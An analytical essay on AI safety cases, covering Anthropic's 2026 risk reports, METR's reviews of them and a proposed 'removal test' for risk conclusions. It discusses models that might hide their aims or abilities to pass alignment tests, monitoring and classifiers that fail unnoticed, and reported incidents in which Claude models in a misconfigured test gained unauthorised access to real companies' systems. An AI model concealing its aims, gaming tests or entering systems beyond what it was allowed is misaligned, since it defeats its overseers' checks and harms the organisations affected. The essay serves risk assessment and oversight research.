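A safety case is mainly a written argument, though it can include numbers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and narrower claims underneath.

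Suppose a developer wants to offer a model with strong hacking skills to 200 security companies. Its main claim might be that criminals will get very little use out of the model. To support this, it claims that its vetting rejects nearly all criminals, that its staff will notice misuse by any who get through, and that someone will close their accounts before they do much harm.

For the claim about vetting, the evidence might be a trial in which testers applied on behalf of 50 fake companies and the vetting team approved two. Whoever makes the case then has to explain why 2 in 50 is good enough, when the true rate could be as high as 14%. They must also give reasons to believe that the fakes were as convincing as real criminals would be, and that the vetting team would do as well with 2,000 applications a month as with 50. A sceptic who thinks the fakes were too crude can challenge that step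 without disputing the trial's result.

A safety case is the most natural way to include documents and testimony. The developer can cite a manager's assurance that the team will close accounts quickly, but it has to explain why that assurance is reliable, for example because the team met its deadline in three unannounced drills.

People writing a safety case may look for reassurance instead of problems, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. A long and orderly document can also be persuasive even when one of its claims has almost no evidence to support it.

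### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and his co-authors at the University of York presented their criticism at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They think researchers who write safety cases about AI alignment have taken the name and basic idea from safety engineering but left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI safety cases are written. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Alignment researchers have mostly written cases for the decision to deploy a finished model, and these cases rely on not having found problems in it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design. A test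 flight without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.

They also found a gap in AISI's template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The template puts evidence directly under one of its claims, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to connect the two. In the vetting example, this would be like writing "2 of 50" under the claim without explaining how that result supports it.

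Researchers also disagree about when evidence about the company itself matters. Feakins and colleagues read one paper on safety cases as implying that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that these arguments matter more for more capable systems, because a company that cannot see inside a powerful model depends more on careful people. This seems right, since many problems in a developer's control structure have nothing to do with the model.

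The criticism could also undermine the argument for using safety cases at all. Their advocates point to their record in nuclear power and aviation, but if AI developers don't use the techniques that produced that record, it is weak evidence of how well their own documents will work. They could end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made.

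An engine designer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet predict from a training plan how a model will behave, so AI assessments have to rely more heavily on tests of the finished model. Evidence from earlier in development should still be included, and developers have begun to include it. Anthropic's August report has sections on its experience with earlier models, its training processes and its review before internal deployment, although the company still has to show that these processes produce the behaviour it wants.

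Some people who work on AI safety doubt the approach for a different reason. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that companies' claims about the danger of people losing control of AI are too "high-level and imprecise" for an outsider to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' training may have taught models to do well on the tests without making them safer. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking claims and more time forming hypotheses and looking for new evidence,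 as scientists do.

Cotra's objection is more serious, because nobody knows how to make some of the necessary measurements, and better notation won't change that. But anyone who tries to write a full safety case will soon find out which measurements are missing. Finding those gaps may be the best use of a safety case for loss of control at present.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report, which covers February to July 2026, is 186 pages long and organised much like a safety case. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of it, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" risk. Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims, mostly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2".

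| Subject | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Capability | Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal |
| Tendencies | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; unknown severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely; expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low; the risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low |
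| Safeguards | Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to mitigate it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive |
| The analysis | The threat modelling is sufficient |

The safeguards are weakest against unknown, pervasive misalignment, so the risk assessment depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases that claim on four narrower ones, about earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and their alignment tests. It rates each as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger claim, but only if they would not all be wrong at once. A model skilled at hiding its aims could have passed the alignment tests, and if its predecessors had the same skill, experience with them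 would be falsely reassuring too.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

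Mowshowitz (2026) summed this up in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. These positions are compatible because a reviewer can find the methodology weak and still accept the conclusion on other evidence, such as the model's limited capability.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, without being able to tell.

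METR had agreed with Anthropic before, for somewhat different reasons. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Reviewing Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

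Agreeing with a company's conclusion is thus different from approving its reasoning, and METR has sometimes done one without the other on the automation of AI research as well. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. After studying the August report with much more access to internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which a record of the "low" conclusion alone would omit.

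### When a conclusion expires

Limited capability is a strong reason to call a risk low, but only while the limit lasts. The developer is working hard to remove that limit, and its next model may not have it.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, whereas AISI's uses an 80% success rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would have grown by about 85% between 15 July and the publication of METR's misalignment review on 20 October (2^(3.2/3.6) ≈ 1.85). A judgement about July's models was therefore already a poor guide to October's, although a longer horizon on software tasks does not mean that a model is 85% closer to escaping control.

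Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a company may not notice when its conclusion no longer holds. The security commentator makes the same point about Anthropic, which kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

Conclusions that rest on other factors expire too, but for different reasons. One based on vetting may stop being true when the company admits ten times as many customers. One based on governance may stop being true if the person who was willing to halt a launch leaves. If a conclusion rests mainly on alignment training, the company has to establish that conclusion again for every newly trained model.

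A company that knows which factor a conclusion depends on therefore knows what to monitor. After METR's October review, Anthropic could not reasonably assume that its "low" rating would hold until something went wrong. It would need better safeguards or better evidence of alignment before its models exceeded the limits METR had relied on.

### The removal test

The METR reviews suggest a procedure that an assessor could use for any release:

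1. State the threat model and the conclusion, for example that the expected harm from a particular kind of misuse is low.
2. List the evidence for each factor, with its date and who produced it.
3. Take away the evidence for one factor at a time, as if it had turned out to be worthless, and ask whether the conclusion survives.
4. Look for common causes that could make several pieces of evidence wrong, or several safeguards fail, together.
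5. Set a date on which the conclusion expires, and list the events that would end it sooner.

A single incident can be evidence about more than one part of the risk. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position from which it later retreated. The incidents were certainly evidence that containment had failed, but they could also be evidence about what the models tend to do when the situation does not match their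 instructions. An assessor who lists them under only one of these headings is assuming that they are not evidence for the other.

METR's March review contains a real example of the third step. METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use, which showed how much its conclusion depended on them. In the October review, most of the support came from the limits on capability and would have remained without Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

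The fourth step is necessary because removing one factor at a time can miss a failure that affects several factors at once. If a filter and a vetting programme would each be enough to keep harm low, removing either one leaves the conclusion unchanged, so both look dispensable. But a rushed launch could weaken both. Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. For example, Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may well catch errors but should not count as a fully independent opinion on whether Claude models are safe.

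The table applies the procedure to Anthropic's November 2026 decision to offer Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. It tests the conclusion that the expected harm from this one threat model is low.

| Step | Finding | If the evidence is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Criminals pose as a security company, get an account and use the model to break into hospital networks | – |
| Capability | Mythos Preview, an older model, finished AISI's simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | No change, because this evidence never supported the conclusion |
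| Access | Anthropic verifies applicants, but has published no rate of wrong approvals | The conclusion fails |
| Governance | Anthropic hosts the model and can close accounts, but has published no figure for how quickly it detects misuse | The conclusion survives only if vetting almost never fails |
| Common causes | Pressure for revenue could speed up vetting and overload the people who investigate alerts; a stolen password avoids vetting and may look like normal use | – |
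| Expiry | 9 February 2027, three months after release, or sooner if Anthropic offers a stronger model, loosens the filters or admits many more customers | – |

The case for this release rests mainly on vetting, whereas METR based its judgement about misalignment mainly on limited capability. Another capability test would do little to strengthen the case for the release. Anthropic would learn more by sending fake applicants through its own verification programme.

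The three-month limit is a matter of judgement. It is a little shorter than the doubling time of METR's time horizons, and Anthropic took only five months to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. With fixed dates, a review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) likewise found it more promising to assess a company at regular intervals than to assess each model once, at release. Regular assessments would also cover internal use.

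### The missing inputs

The table lacks the two most useful numbers, which are how often vetting approves the wrong people and how long it takes to notice misuse and close an account. Without them, a Bayesian network would have to rely on guesses, as the release multipliers for cybercrime do, and a safety case would make claims with little evidence to support them.

Incident data is also thin, partly because incidents are hard to find. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases like the four above, and the agent found three. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further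 cases as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody seems to have known about it when METR reviewed that model in March. The incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's point about weeks of public use without a major problem. But it shows that a finding of "no known incidents" depends partly on how hard people have looked. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 in its own tests, so an analyst has to collect incidents from several organisations, which may define and record them differently.

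Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the security commentator, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anyone assessing risk during that period would have counted the classifiers as working.

Some evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern for both safety and business. But because of the redactions, nobody else can run the removal test on METR's conclusions. This matters more than usual because METR says that much of the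 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists can reach their own views and see which evaluators are competent. Competitors could also learn which safety methods work. But sharing those methods is hard to separate from Anthropic's worry, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its research agents may also reveal how it uses them to do research. Failure rates are easier to publish. For example, a company could report that its vetting wrongly approved 2 of 50 test applicants without explaining how those two got through.

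*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsolved problems into three types: those on which scientists have no consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it properly. It covers every stage from planning to mitigation, and warns that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them.

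The types call for different remedies. Working out how to test whether a model would undermine its developer's control is a scientific problem that may take years to solve. Developers who start a safety case only when a model is ready for release depart from established practice, and they could correct this by starting earlier. Measuring how often vetting fails is probably a problem of implementation. Banks and airports already send testers to try to get past their checks, and an AI company could do the same this month.
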